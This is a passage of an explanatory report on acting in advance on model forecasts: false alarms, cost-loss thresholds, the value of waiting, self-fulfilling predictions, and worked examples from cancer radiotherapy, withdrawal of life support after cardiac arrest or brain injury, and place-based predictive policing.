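# Acting on AI forecasts before the event: how pre-emptive decisions go wrong and how to keep the option of waiting

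## What it means to act on a forecast before the event

Predictive models estimate how likely it is that a patient will die within the year, a river will flood next week, a burglary will take place on a particular street tonight, or a rival state is preparing to attack. Each of these is a forecast, a model's estimate about a future event, usually given as a probability. Hospitals, aid agencies, police forces and defence ministries use forecasts to decide what to do in advance. Pre-emptive action is any step they take because of a forecast, before the event happens or clear evidence of it appears.

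Acting before an event is often sensible. A town that evacuates before a hurricane arrives does better than one that waits for the flood. The arithmetic for deciding when to act early comes largely from weather forecasting, where it works well because a forecast doesn't affect the storm. Forecasts about people often do affect them, which causes much of the trouble in medicine, policing and defence. Even without this effect, the arithmetic explains much of what goes wrong, so this report covers it first.

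### Base rates, false alarms and misses

A false alarm is a forecast of an event that would not have occurred, and a miss is a failure to forecast one that does. The number of each depends on the model's quality and on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases the model covers.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are real, a base rate of 1%. A model catches 90% of the real cases, so it flags 90 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms. Of the 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15%. A flag is therefore far more likely to be a false alarm than a real case, though someone who knows only the 90% and 5% rates could easily think it makes the event close to certain. False alarms dominate because there are 99 times as many cases that aren't real as cases that are. The model is still useful, since a flag raises the probability from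 1% to about 15%.

With the same error rates and a base rate of one in 10,000, only about one flag in 550 would be right. Some events have no known base rate, such as the surprise nuclear attack that a Soviet computer model was meant to predict during the Cold War.

Some writers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of non-events that a model flags (5% in the example), and others use it to mean the share of warnings that turn out false (85%). The second figure can be very high even when everyone acts sensibly. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* used a model of storm movement built from historical hurricane tracks. It found that American officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. Whether that is too many depends on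 what an evacuation costs and what it saves.

### How high a probability is high enough

Suppose that acting costs C and averts a loss L that the event would otherwise cause. If the event has probability p, not acting costs pL on average, while acting costs C whether or not the event happens. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than the action threshold C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the version for users of weather forecasts, in which a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss is worth taking whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

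By this test, the 15% flag is worth acting on if the action costs less than about 15% of the loss it prevents. A phone call to check on a patient would pass easily, but an operation with serious risks might not. The answer also depends on whose costs are counted in C. If an agency gets the credit for averting L while the people it wrongly flags bear most of C, it will set its threshold too low, and the error will not be visible in the formula.

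The threshold also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events with a forecast of 15% should happen about 15% of the time. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, in which case comparing its output with C/L is an error.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, puts base rate, errors and costs into one condition. Write s for the base rate, H for the share of real events that the system flags, F for the share of non-events that it flags, and r for C/L. Following the warnings beats never acting only if

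H/F > [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − s)/s].

In the example of 10,000 cases, H/F is 18 and (1 − s)/s is 99, so r has to be below about 0.15, the same answer as before. As events become rarer, (1 − s)/s grows without limit. Hit rates also typically fall towards zero for the most extreme events. Stephenson shows that in this limit, a warning system can do better on average than doing nothing only if it issues warnings much less often than the events occur.

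Stephenson also looked at unusually large total losses, the sort that could ruin someone, and found that keeping these low takes more warnings than keeping the average loss low. In an example with a base rate of one in 30 and a cost-loss ratio of one in ten, the average loss was lowest when the system flagged 8% of non-events, while the large losses were lowest when it flagged 23%. So two people with the same forecasts and costs can reasonably disagree about how many false alarms to accept if one wants to minimise the average loss and the other wants to avoid ruin.

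### What waiting is worth

So far the decision has been a single choice between acting and not acting. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, objected that this neglects the value of waiting for updated forecasts. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, they replaced "protect or don't protect" with "protect or wait", a choice repeated every six hours as the forecast changes. The value of waiting is the expected saving from deciding after more evidence arrives, minus the cost of the delay.

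Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 and would cause a loss of 100, and acting costs 20. Acting now costs 20, while never acting costs 30 on average. Since 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.2, acting is the right choice under the one-off rule.

Suppose a further signal will appear in 90% of the cases where the event is coming and in 10% of those where it is not. Someone who waits and acts only if the signal appears will act with probability 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, at an average cost of 6.8. The event comes without a signal with probability 0.03, which adds 3. Waiting therefore costs 9.8 on average, less than half the cost of acting now, provided that late action still prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only 80%, the remaining loss of 20 occurs in the 27% of cases where the event is coming and the signal appears, which adds 5.4.

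| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | 30 |
| Act now | 20 |
| Wait, and late action averts the whole loss | 9.8 |
| Wait, and late action averts 80% of the loss | 15.2 |
| Wait, and late action averts about 62% of the loss | 20 |

Waiting helps because the signal moves the probability of the event well away from the threshold of 0.2. The probability starts at 0.3, rises to about 0.79 if the signal appears, and falls to under 0.05 if it does not. A signal that left the probability above 0.2 whether or not it appeared would not change the decision, so it would have no value.

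Delay can also make action more expensive. In Regnier and Harr's model, preparing for a hurricane costs more as the lead time shrinks. In the calculation above, waiting is still better if late action averts the whole loss and costs less than 50, two and a half times the early price.

Waiting for the signal also means acting about one time in three instead of every time. *Prediction Technologies and Optimal Loss Prevention* finds a similar pattern in a more general model, where the best response becomes less frequent and more intense as predictions improve. False alarms then affect fewer people, though each remaining one is presumably worse for those it affects.

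The sum leaves out two things that matter a great deal outside meteorology. One is that some actions are irreversible. Suppose that acting on a false alarm also destroys something worth 50 that nobody can restore. Acting now then costs 55 on average, far more than doing nothing, while waiting costs only 13.3. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, adds that waiting for further information gains nothing if that information cannot resolve the ignorance. Sometimes the event itself is irreversible, and late action may then avert nothing.

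The other omission is that the action may change the probability. Suppose an action costs 20 and averts 80% of a loss of 100. At a probability of 0.3, the total expected cost of acting is 26, compared with 30 for not acting. But if acting raises the probability to 0.6, its total expected cost becomes 32, which is worse than doing nothing. A decision-maker couldn't learn this from the original forecast of 0.3, however accurate it was.

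### Forecasts that bring about or prevent the event

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the problem its name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank fails, which makes the rumour true. Merton remarks that public predictions about human affairs become part of the situation they describe, whereas predictions about Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. In another of his examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it.

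A forecast is self-fulfilling if the response to it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if the response makes the event less likely. Merton mentioned the self-defeating kind only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", but it is at least as common in everyday forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes both kinds in hospitals. A forecast that a discharged patient will soon be back can defeat itself by prompting follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, while a forecast of death can fulfil itself by leading doctors to withdraw treatment.

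Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions for calling a forecast self-fulfilling. The outcome must be one that would have been different if the people involved had believed something different, and at least some of them must misunderstand what happened. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but this does not count because they all know that is why they do it. A teacher who gives extra attention to a supposedly promising pupil, and then sees the pupil do well, naturally concludes that the promise was there all along. The mistake is reasonable, since beliefs often do just reflect the facts.

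King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, loosen Biggs's test. They count a forecast as self-fulfilling if its use actually brought the outcome about, even if the same outcome would have happened without it. Their example is a careless bonfire, which causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started another. They prefer this definition because, in practice, it is often easier to see that a forecast helped to produce an outcome than to say what would have happened otherwise.

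King and Mertens's main argument is that self-fulfilling forecasts hide their own errors. People can normally recognize a bad forecast because the predicted event doesn't happen, but a self-fulfilling forecast comes true however bad it is, so nobody notices the error. In their example, police captains all receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. Nobody knows that a software fault has made the predictions random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places. The patrols record more crime there, and after a month the predictions look good. A second captain rotates which officers cover those places, without changing how many, and finds no more crime there than anywhere else. A third sends officers away from those places to spare them stress, so the police notice less crime there. The second and third captains discover that something is wrong, while the first becomes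 more confident in the predictions.

This is a thought experiment, and King and Mertens concede that even the first captain would see some predictions fail, because patrols do not guarantee arrests. But the mechanism only requires that people's responses to the forecast affect the outcome measure, as they plainly do with recorded crime. Checking predictions against results will then tend to make wrong predictions look correct, even though it seems like diligent quality control.

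The third captain's position is harder than it looks, though. When a forecast fails after somebody has acted on it, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the action may have worked. The failure gives the captain a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

### Accurate after deployment, and good for whom?

Economists argued about this long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecaster can take the forecast's effect into account. Their argument can be shown on a graph of the outcome against the forecast, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.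 If the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal, where outcome and forecast are equal, at some point. The forecast at that point is still true after publication.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. A prediction is performative when its use changes the outcome it predicts. In the paper's opening example, a bank rates a borrower as risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine learning theory usually assumes that the distribution of data stays the same whichever model is deployed. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model's parameters θ, write it as D(θ), and judge the model by its average error on the data that its deployment produces.

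A model is performatively stable if, once it is in use, no other model would have a lower error on the resulting data. It is performatively optimal if no other model, used in its place, would have a lower error on the data that would then result.

One of the paper's examples, with numbers added, shows how the stable model differs from the optimal one. Suppose that borrowers of a certain type would default 70% of the time, and that every percentage point by which the model's forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the true rate. If the model forecasts 70%, 74% will default. The bank retrains it to forecast 74%, and 74.8% default. Repeated retraining settles at the stable model, which forecasts 75% and is correct. The optimal model forecasts about 83%, and about 77% default. It overstates the risk, but its average squared error is slightly lower because its higher forecast moves the default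 rate further from 50%, which makes defaults easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second route to a low error *steering*, as opposed to learning. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that come back give no reason to change the model. Ordinary practice leads towards stable models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on one when the error measure is well behaved and the world does not respond too strongly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any continually updated model whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

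In the bank example, both models lead more of these borrowers to default than otherwise would have. Both standards measure only forecast error, so neither reflects the extra defaults. A model can stay accurate after deployment, and even be "optimal" in this predictive sense, while making people's lives worse.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find forecasts that stay calibrated however they influence outcomes, which largely answers Morgenstern. He then shows that equally accurate forecasts can lead to very different outcomes. In his example, an event's true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who stays around 50% is almost perfectly calibrated but can say nothing useful about any single case. If the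 forecast is 0%, the event happens 1% of the time, and if the forecast is 100%, it happens 99% of the time. These two forecasts get equally good scores, the best available. If the event is a death, the choice between them is what matters most, but predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one.

A designer can instead score a model on outcomes, and Perdomo notes that the mathematics allows this. But the output is then no longer an honest estimate of what will happen. King and Mertens argue that a "prediction" stops being a prediction once everyone involved knows it is only a means of producing its outcome.

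### The outcome nobody gets to see

To know whether a pre-emptive action was right, we would need to know what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this missing counterfactual once someone has acted.

If an agency acts on all 585 flags and the action always works, none of the 90 real events happens. The records then show 585 warnings followed by nothing, and the year's only 10 events are among the cases the model did not flag. Judged by these records, the model looks worse than useless. A model that flagged 585 cases at random would leave the same record for its flagged cases, but about 94 events would happen among its unflagged cases instead of 10. An agency that knows the old base rate might notice that events have fallen from 100 a year to 10, as long as nothing else changed in the meantime. An agency that acted only once, on one warning of one event, has no event rates to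 compare.

The records can also spoil the next model if the agency retrains on them without noting where it intervened. The new model will then treat features that used to signal danger as signs of safety. Fybish and Susnjak describe this for hospital readmissions, where successful follow-up care changes the link between a patient's characteristics and the outcome. This is a feedback loop, in which actions based on a model produce the data used to update it. A feedback loop can also make a risk look larger, as when the first police captain's arrest figures go back into the software.

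Switching models does not solve the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that people can generally learn nothing from data gathered under one model about how another would have performed in use. The dependable remedy is a comparison group for whom nobody acts on the forecast. King and Mertens recommend this where possible, but add that people tend to want forecasts precisely when they feel they cannot wait for an experiment. When the forecast is of a death or an attack, withholding the response from a random half of cases may be unthinkable.

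### Why people go along with the machine

Most institutions that use such models keep a person formally in charge. Software that informs or recommends while a person decides is called a decision-support system. The person is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, makes them less likely to do so.

People can treat a prediction as credible for reasons other than good evidence, and some of these have little to do with machines. King and Mertens list several. The predictor may have an impressive reputation, or the job may require people to defer to it. The prediction may be welcome, or colleagues may already be relying on it. It may be the only prediction available, or the procedure may call for one. Software often meets several of these conditions at once. Organisations also tend to separate the people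 who build a model from the people who use it, and King and Mertens quote management advice that recommends this. A manager who sees a screen of "necessary actions" without the error rates behind them is poorly placed to work out that a flag is right 15% of the time.

Experience on the job may not correct this. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, each one that comes true makes users trust the model more and rely more readily on the next forecast. Officials also have an incentive to act on warnings, because they will have to answer for overriding one before a disaster. If they act on a false alarm, they can usually say that the action worked, which is very hard to disprove because no one can observe what would have happened without it.

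## Withholding treatment from patients predicted to die

Doctors use survival forecasts in two opposite ways. Sometimes they treat the patients with the worst outlook, as when they prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack. But when a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, they may keep it for those with the best outlook, and so withhold it from patients predicted to die whose deaths it might have prevented.

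### A survival model that picks the wrong patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. It decides to reserve radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are worth it for them. Researchers use the centre's past records to build a model that predicts whether a patient will be alive in six months based on how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model correctly gives them a lower chance of survival, and the centre stops treating them.

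But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre now gives radiotherapy to patients who gain nothing from it and withholds it from those who would have benefited.

To illustrate the effect on the model's score with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Suppose also that radiotherapy doubles six-month survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but makes no difference for those with slow-growing ones.

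| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Average survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC is the usual measure of discrimination, which is how well a model ranks cases by risk. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With only two groups, the formula that van Amsterdam and colleagues use reduces to the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were in patients with fast-growing ones. Both shares are 60% when everyone gets radiotherapy, so the AUC is 0.6. Under the new policy, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow-growing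 tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast-growing ones, which gives an AUC of 0.71.

Twenty more people have died, and the model looks better. The centre could have halved its use of radiotherapy without any extra deaths by treating only the fast-growing tumours. Average survival would have stayed at 50% and the AUC at 0.60.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if using it gives some group of patients a worse expected outcome than they had under the earlier policy. They call a model, together with its treatment threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, is at least as high after deployment as before. This is more technical than the ordinary sense, in which a forecast helps bring about the death it predicts. The radiotherapy model meets both definitions.

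### When a better score means harm

The proofs cover a deliberately simple situation. The model sorts patients by one yes-or-no feature that doctors previously ignored. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one, and afterwards they treat only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. Since only one group's treatment changes, the AUC rises if that group's outcomes move further from the other group's, and falls if they move closer.

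Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the model is always self-fulfilling if the treatment improves survival in both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with the better outlook. If doctors used to treat everyone, the model is also harmful, because one group has lost a treatment that worked. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was beforehand, so a high AUC in validation studies does not rule out either problem.

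A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what doctors did before:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the better outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the better outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the worse outlook | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
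| Patients with the worse outlook | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The bottom row fits the introduction of a preventive drug. If the drug works, high-risk patients have fewer heart attacks and become harder to tell apart from low-risk patients, so the AUC falls. A hospital that dropped the model because of the lower AUC would lose a tool that saves lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models arise only under unusual conditions. They found such models without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases where the treatment helped one group and hurt the other. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

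Checking calibration would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example. The model forecast 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of those patients survived once the centre stopped treating them. But a model that improves care loses its calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, treatment did not change or the change did not affect the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment.

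"Useless" is a little strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had stopped treating slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 40% and 60% and the forecasts would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects. The theorem also applies only to a model that nobody updates. As in the bank example, retraining on the new records would make the forecasts correct again, but they would then reflect the harm already done.

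It is unclear how far the formal results apply to real hospitals, where models use many features, doctors don't always follow thresholds, and past treatment was rarely all or nothing. Without the simplifying assumptions behind those results, a change in AUC alone doesn't show whether a model helped or harmed patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave the more complicated cases to later work, and they recommend the table only for judging, after the fact, models that hospitals deployed without proper evaluation. Even so, one medically plausible case is enough to support their warning that good discrimination after deployment is not evidence of safety.

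Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* that such models were not widely used in Britain's National Health Service when the paper came out. Intensive care provides better evidence about real patients, because doctors there already act on forecasts of death, mostly without machine learning.

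### Withdrawing life support

Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. Over the following days, doctors use reflexes, brain scans, blood tests and recordings of brain activity to judge whether the patient will recover. If the outlook is poor, they may withdraw life support after talking to the family. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* describes withdrawal of life support as the most common cause of death among these patients.

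*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors and family let him die after several tests pointed to severe brain damage. The decision may well have been reasonable, but his doctors will never learn whether he would have woken up.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to fill this gap by asking experts. They studied 2,391 patients admitted to a single centre between 2010 and 2022 who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 died in circumstances that left it unclear whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have withheld some treatment from them too. A group of three or four specialists, from a panel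 of 38, reviewed each case, and each specialist estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

Elmer and colleagues' main finding is that 64% of these patients might have recovered, but this counts every patient whom at least one expert gave a 1% or greater chance of recovery. All the experts reviewing a case gave at least that chance for only 16% of patients. When the threshold was raised to 10%, at least one expert judged that the patient met it in 14% of cases, and all the reviewing experts agreed for only 18 patients. The median estimate of the chance of recovery was below 1%.

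The experts may have been too pessimistic. They knew that these patients had died, and they had gained their experience in a field where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken predictions. To check for this, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The experts typically gave them a better than even chance, which is reassuring about clear recoveries but less so about doubtful cases. Without some judgement of this kind, the data show only that the share of good outcomes in the whole cohort could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the uncertain patients would have recovered, to 86%, if all of them would have.

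Their figures on timing are also worrying. A quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest, and half within 76 hours. Yet a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up. The protocol for a current international trial, set out in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, rules out withdrawal on neurological grounds alone in the first 72 hours.

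### Places where doctors rarely withdraw support

Korea offers a more direct test, because doctors there seldom withdraw life support. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) analysed a registry in which doctors withdrew it from only 12 of 1,373 patients. A patient forecast to have a poor outcome could therefore recover and prove the forecast wrong.

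Youn and colleagues tested a rule from two European medical societies that classes a poor outcome as likely when an unconscious patient has at least two of several warning signs, such as absent eye reflexes, severely abnormal brain activity, or signs of widespread brain damage on a scan. Of 660 patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day, 108 were living independently six months after their cardiac arrest. The rule classed a poor outcome as likely for none of them, and for 58% of the other 552, who died or were left severely disabled, comatose or in a vegetative state.

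Single warning signs were much less reliable. Brain swelling on an early CT scan wrongly flagged 9 of the 99 patients who had the scan and recovered. A weak motor response to pain, which doctors use as a first screen, flagged 59 of the 108 who recovered. (Youn and colleagues print a lower error rate for the motor response, but their own group totals fit only if two of the counts in that row have changed places.)

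These results suggest that doctors who follow the full rule will seldom withdraw support from someone who would have recovered. The rule was tested on only 108 recoveries, so its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Withdrawal also did not cause most of the deaths, since 68% of the 660 patients died within six months even though doctors rarely withdrew support. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* provides similar evidence. The doctors in that study usually observed patients for at least seven days before deciding. They followed some patients who stayed on life support despite poor test results, and found no unexpected late recoveries.

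The risk is greater for patients whom the rule doesn't flag. In the Korean data, all 108 patients who recovered were among the roughly 340 it didn't flag, so nearly one in three of that group did well. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors in a German cohort limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but limiting treatment early in uncertain cases would probably lead to deaths that following the rule itself would not.

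Even the Korean evidence is not entirely free of the problem. Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors who expect a patient to die may treat that patient less intensively, even in places where they would never switch off a ventilator. The analysis also leaves out 256 patients who died before the fourth day.

### Brain injuries and slow recoveries

The case for caution is stronger after a severe head injury. Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, matched patients who died after life support was withdrawn with patients who were about as likely to have it withdrawn but stayed on it. The data covered 1,392 intensive-care patients at 18 American trauma centres, according to the hospital group Mass General Brigham. Of the 56 matched patients who stayed on life support and had a known outcome at six months, 31 had died. More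 than 30% of the 25 survivors, or about one in seven of the 56, had regained at least partial independence.

Matching can only account for what a registry records. If doctors continued treating some patients because they looked better in ways that nobody wrote down, the comparison overstates the survival chances of those who died. This is less of a problem with the Korean cardiac data, because doctors there kept nearly everyone on support.

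Recovery from these injuries can also be slow. A study described in UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) followed patients at the Pittsburgh hospital group for two years. More than a third of those who were fully dependent at three months had regained at least partial independence by the end. Shawn Eagle, who led the study, said that patients who go on to recover well often don't follow commands until about two weeks after the injury, while withdrawal of treatment often comes within the first three days. Waiting could be very valuable in such cases, because the most informative sign has not yet had time to appear.

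Some patients recovered independence despite a high predicted risk from IMPACT, a standard model of brain injury outcomes. Even a well-calibrated model would have such exceptions. If doctors withdraw life support from everyone with a 90% predicted risk, the one in ten who would have recovered will also die. Eagle said that such models were never meant for decisions about individual patients.

Waiting also has drawbacks, including more weeks of intensive care and the possibility of surviving with a disability the patient would not have wanted. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that families can reasonably choose to withdraw treatment even when they think recovery is possible. With a better forecast, families would still have to make that choice, but they would have a more accurate idea of what they were giving up.

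### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

The radiotherapy model predicted how patients would fare under the centre's old policy, but the centre needed to know how each patient would fare with and without radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each option or estimate the difference directly. With the illustrative numbers, a model that predicts both outcomes would give 40% survival with treatment and 20% without for fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for slow-growing ones. Ranking patients by expected benefit from treatment, instead of by how long they are likely to live, would reverse the centre's choice and give priority to those with fast-growing tumours.

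These models are much harder to build. The centre had treated everyone, so its records contained no untreated patients, and no method could have recovered the 20% figure from them. Records of life support often lack patients who were kept on it despite a very poor prognosis, because there are few of them, but Korean hospitals supply some of these missing cases.

Even when the records include both treated and untreated patients, doctors usually had reasons for treating some and not others. If they gave a drug mainly to the sickest, for example, simply comparing the two groups could make a good drug look deadly. The comparison works only if the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Otherwise, the modeller needs large randomised trials with detailed information on each patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that such a model still needs its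 own evaluation, ideally a trial in which only some caregivers have access to it.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests an easier fix, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Developers could also train a model on patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would weaken the feedback loop, but those patients are unlikely to be typical, because doctors presumably had some reason to keep treating them.

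Predictions for each treatment can also go out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to decide who may have ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which might exclude patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. ECMO might later improve enough to save many of these patients, but the hospital would not find out because none of them would receive it.

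### Drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct forecast

A model that gives only one survival figure leaves the doctor to work out what difference treatment would make. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong even when the forecast is correct and the doctor reasons perfectly. Suppose a model gives a cancer patient two months to live. That forecast can support opposite decisions, depending on how the doctor believes the patients in the training data were treated. If they had received very little treatment, aggressive treatment might help. If they had already received the most aggressive treatment available, palliative care would be kinder.

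Nyberg and colleagues simulate a clinician who uses the forecast to update their beliefs about how past patients were treated and how well the treatment works, and then chooses a dose based on those beliefs. In the simulation, a patient's survival is 12 months, minus 0.1 months per kilogram of body weight, plus one month per unit of the drug. The clinician can give 10 or 20 units, and chooses 20 only if the extra 10 seem likely to add more than five months.

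In a hypothetical case, a patient weighs 80 kg. Past patients of that weight received 12 units of a drug on average and lived 16 months, so a good model forecasts 16 months. The clinician rightly believes that each unit adds a month, but wrongly thinks those patients received 30 units, and so would have expected them to live 34 months. To make sense of the forecast, the clinician concludes that each unit adds only about 0.4 months. Ten extra units would then add four months, too few to justify the higher dose. The clinician gives 10 units and the patient lives 14 months, instead of the 24 that 20 units would have brought. Without the forecast, the clinician would have kept the correct belief about the drug and given the higher dose.

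This arithmetic leaves out the clinician's uncertainty, which the full simulation includes. The clinician's error changes the dose only if they believe past doses were more than twice what they really were. Smaller errors still distort the clinician's view of the drug.

The forecast can also correct a clinician's mistake. If the clinician knows the past doses but underestimates the drug's effect, a forecast of 16 months shows that the drug works better than they thought. In the simulations, clinicians who were wrong only about the treatment's effect made better decisions with the forecast than without it. Wrong beliefs about past patients' characteristics, such as their weight, could do harm only when the model had the wrong mathematical form.

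The forecast of 16 months was already right about patients who received the old doses, and the simulated clinician makes no errors of reasoning, so neither better calibration nor clearer thinking would help. Real doctors do make such errors, and they might ignore the forecast or simply defer to it. Nyberg and colleagues tested no real clinicians or patients, and their simulations cover only simple linear relationships and a single forecast. They propose asking doctors, before a hospital deploys a model, what they believe about its training data, then simulating the resulting decisions and correcting any belief that leads to harm. In the example, telling the clinician what doses the earlier patients had received would be enough, and recent reporting guidelines already call for developers to provide this information.

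## Sending police where a model predicts crime

King and Mertens imagined a police captain whose extra patrols made random predictions look accurate. Real police departments have used models built on past crime, and most of the evidence on how well those models worked dates from the 2010s.

### From crime reports to a patrol map

Place-based forecasting predicts where crime will happen, not who will commit it. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues describe a system they tested in Los Angeles. Two of them co-founded PredPol, which sold crime forecasts to police departments.

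The system divided the city into squares 150 metres on a side, about the size of a city block. The software received the date, time, type and address of each burglary, car theft and theft from a vehicle that police recorded. Early each morning it re-estimated its model from the past 365 days of reports and scored every square. The 20 highest-scoring squares in each police division went onto a map for the coming shift. Officers received the map at roll call and patrolled the marked squares when they had time.

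A square's score is its expected rate of crime at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, tᵢ is the time of each past crime, and the sum adds the temporary rise in risk after each one. Each crime sets off θ more on average, and the effect fades at rate ω. Seismologists use the same kind of equation for aftershocks. Suppose, for illustration, that μ is 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. The day after a burglary, the expected rate is about 0.028, nearly three times the background rate. A month later it is back to about 0.011.

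The equation uses no information about individuals. It also has no term for where officers have been, so it treats a crime that a patrol found the same as one that a victim reported.

### How a small difference grows

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a simple model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* to show what this can lead to. Each day, one officer visits one of two districts, A or B. The officer chooses at random, but is more likely to pick the district with more recorded crime. The officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and records each one, which raises that district's chance of a visit the next day. Nobody records crime in the district the officer doesn't visit.

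Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so B should get 11 of every 21 visits, or 52.4%. The table shows an even simpler version, where the crimes found in each 1,000 days determine the patrols for the next 1,000.

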